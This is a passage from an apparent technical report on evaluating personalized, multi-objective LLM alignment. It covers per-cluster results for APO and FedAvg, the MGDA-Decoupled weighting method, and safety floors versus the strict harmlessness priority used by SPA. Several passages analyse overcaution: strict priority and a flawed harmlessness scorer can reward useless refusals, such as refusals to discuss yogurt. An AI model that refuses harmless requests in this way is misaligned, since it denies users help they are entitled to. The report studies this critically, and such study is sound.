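Most studies report one hypervolume for the whole model. *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) reports it separately for clusters of clients. Each client has its own weighting and only 20 examples of feedback. The paper's method, APO, groups clients by which objectives have the largest weighted losses, trains a shared starting point for each cluster, and then adapts it to each client. FedAvg, one of the comparison methods, gives all clients the same starting point. The study involved no human participants, so its clusters show how methods behave on divided data but not how common a weighting is among people.

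Cluster C7 stands out in the results for a Qwen model on UltraFeedback, where the objectives were helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. Distance here means inverted generational distance, and lower is better.

| Method | Hypervolume, mean of 8 clusters | Hypervolume, C7 | Distance, mean of 8 clusters | Distance, C7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| FedAvg | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
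| APO | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

APO's mean hypervolume is more than twice its hypervolume in cluster C7, where it has no lead over FedAvg. A reader who saw only the means would expect every client to benefit from switching from FedAvg to APO.

The table doesn't show whether APO neglects C7 or whether C7 is hard to serve. Even the starting model was fairly close to C7's reference front, but if that front comes from the methods being compared, they may all serve the cluster badly. With a Llama model, the cluster labelled C7 had a weighted score slightly above average (0.82 against 0.79), but APO forms clusters from each model's own losses, so this C7 may contain different clients.

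The other dataset, Fed-ChatbotPA, covers helpfulness and safety but has much more feedback about helpfulness. In the tests with Llama, APO's advantage over FedAvg was largest in two clusters whose clients put more weight on helpfulness. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the stronger training signal for helpfulness. The same imbalance could leave users who care more about safety with a worse model, even if the developer took their weightings fully into account.

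### Objectives that fixed weights neglect

Fixed training weights can make such an imbalance worse. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) argue in *MGDA-Decoupled* that these weights can favour objectives that are easier to improve or better represented in the data. If four objectives pull the model one way and harmlessness pulls it another, the four outweigh harmlessness when all five have equal weights.

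Their method sets new weights at every training step. It takes each objective's gradient, which describes how the loss changes with the model's parameters, and divides it by that objective's current loss. It then finds the weights that make the combined vector shortest and applies them to the original gradients. This favours objectives whose loss is still large compared with the size of their gradient, which suggests that they are further from their best value. For example, if two objectives have gradients of equal length at right angles, and losses of 0.6 and 0.3, they get weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

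Vári-Kakas and colleagues tested this on two small models, using GPT-4o to compare the models' responses with the highest-rated ones in UltraFeedback. Compared with equal fixed weights, the method improved the net win rate (wins minus losses) on all four objectives for both models, but only by 0.3 to 1.4 percentage points. The objectives were helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, which overlap considerably. Vári-Kakas and colleagues expect larger gains where objectives conflict more, as helpfulness and harmlessness do, but their experiments did not include harmlessness.

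Treating objectives fairly also differs from treating people fairly. The method produces one compromise for everybody, and it protects an objective equally whether 1% or 99% of people care about it. In the example with A and B, paying more attention to harmlessness might reduce the minority's loss, but both groups would still get the same answers.

### Should every weighting be served?

So far, this report has treated a badly served weighting as a fault in the model. The argument for this is that people have good reasons to disagree about caution, and a developer who leaves out a weighting settles the disagreement for them. The evaluation then also leaves out the people who hold that weighting, so nobody measures what they lose. A nurse asking about lethal doses and a parent choosing an assistant for a child can reasonably want weightings near opposite ends of the scale.

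The argument against unlimited steering is that some answers harm people who have no say in the weighting. For example, a person who puts all the weight on helpfulness may want working instructions for a weapon. Tsoi and Dönmez point out that people can also use the control that balances helpfulness against harmlessness to get less safe answers on purpose, and they treat deciding which trade-offs to offer as a governance question. Kirk and colleagues ask whether some preferences should not count as legitimate feedback, since people can want things that conflict with other people's interests or their own.

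By default, the usual measures reward a model for offering helpful but unsafe answers. If A gains an outcome that scores 1.3 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, its hypervolume rises from 0.66 to 0.69 when the reference point is (0, 0), and from 3.36 to 3.69 when it is (−1, −1). A more distant reference point therefore rewards harmful answers more. Maximum utility loss has a similar problem, because a rival's unsafe outcome in the reference set counts as a loss for A even if A's developer left such answers out deliberately.

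### Safety floors and priority ordering

One reply is to set a minimum harmlessness that every answer must reach and let people steer above it. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a version of this called "priority alignment", in which training improves a secondary objective, such as helpfulness, only after the model meets a threshold on a primary one, such as harmlessness. Unlike a weighted sum, which always allows some trade between the two, this method doesn't let helpfulness make up for falling below the threshold.

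Their method, SPA, uses no human labels. The model writes several responses to a prompt, scores them for harmlessness and helpfulness, and writes an improved version. SPA keeps the improved version only if it beats all the earlier responses on both scores, and filters out prompts where the scores vary too much. It then pairs responses for training, preferring the one with the higher harmlessness score and using helpfulness only to break ties.

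Giving harmlessness strict priority when comparing two responses is more demanding than setting a threshold for it. Suppose one response scores 9 on both qualities and another scores 10 on harmlessness and 2 on helpfulness. With a harmlessness threshold of 8, both pass, and the first is better because it is more helpful. Strict priority favours the second because it scores higher on harmlessness, so this rule can reward useless refusals.

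The results for Llama-3.1-8B, which GPT-4o scored out of 10, show the same difference. On SafeRLHF prompts, SPA raised harmlessness from 9.62 to 9.90 and helpfulness from 5.23 to 7.14. On WildGuard prompts, it raised harmlessness from 8.22 to 8.85 and helpfulness from 6.09 to 6.22. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning reached a harmlessness of 9.79 on WildGuard, but its helpfulness fell to 3.20. The fine-tuned model is therefore better on WildGuard if harmlessness has strict priority. If harmlessness only has to reach 8.5, both models pass and SPA is clearly better because it is much more helpful.

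A floor also changes the results for A and B. The table shows each group's utility when the models can return only outcomes that meet the floor.

| Floor on harmlessness | A, majority | A, minority | B, majority | B, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

With a floor of 0.6, A has only (0.8, 0.7) left, so its dial no longer has any effect. The majority loses 0.08, and the minority, who were already getting that outcome, gain nothing. Any justification for the floor has to come from benefits that the table leaves out, such as protection for people outside the conversation.

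Leaving out every weighting with too little harmlessness doesn't guarantee safe answers. B returns (0.9, 0.2) even to people who put a weight of 0.3 on harmlessness, and would do so until the weight passed about 0.43. It is safer to keep all the weightings, remove unacceptable outcomes from both the model's set and the reference set, and then calculate the losses. A person who wants only helpfulness still counts, but the model's answer is compared with the most helpful answer that meets the floor. For hypervolume, the evaluator can set the reference point's harmlessness at the floor, so outcomes below it add no area. With a floor of 0.4 and zero helpfulness as the other coordinate, A scores 0.26 and B scores 0.20.

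Several of the eleven weightings may then share the same best outcome. With a floor of 0.6, the best outcome available from either model is (0.8, 0.7) at all seven weightings from 0 to 0.6 on harmlessness. A model that produced this one outcome every time would appear to serve seven kinds of people well. Reporting the number of distinct outcomes alongside the average would show this.

The floor also has to apply to individual answers, since a set of answers with an acceptable average can include dangerous ones. But applying it to each answer makes the result depend more on the harmlessness scorer. The scorer that rewarded refusals to discuss yogurt would push a model towards such refusals at every setting, so the user could no longer avoid them by changing the setting.

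A floor also doesn't avoid the disagreement about what counts as harmful. In the abortion example, both answers had an average harmlessness of 6, so a floor of 5 would allow both and a floor of 7 would block both. Neither floor would match what either group considers safe. A floor is easiest to defend where nearly everyone agrees about the harm, as with instructions for a weapon. Where people disagree, the developer can publish the floor, say whose judgments set it, and report how many harmless requests it blocks for each group.
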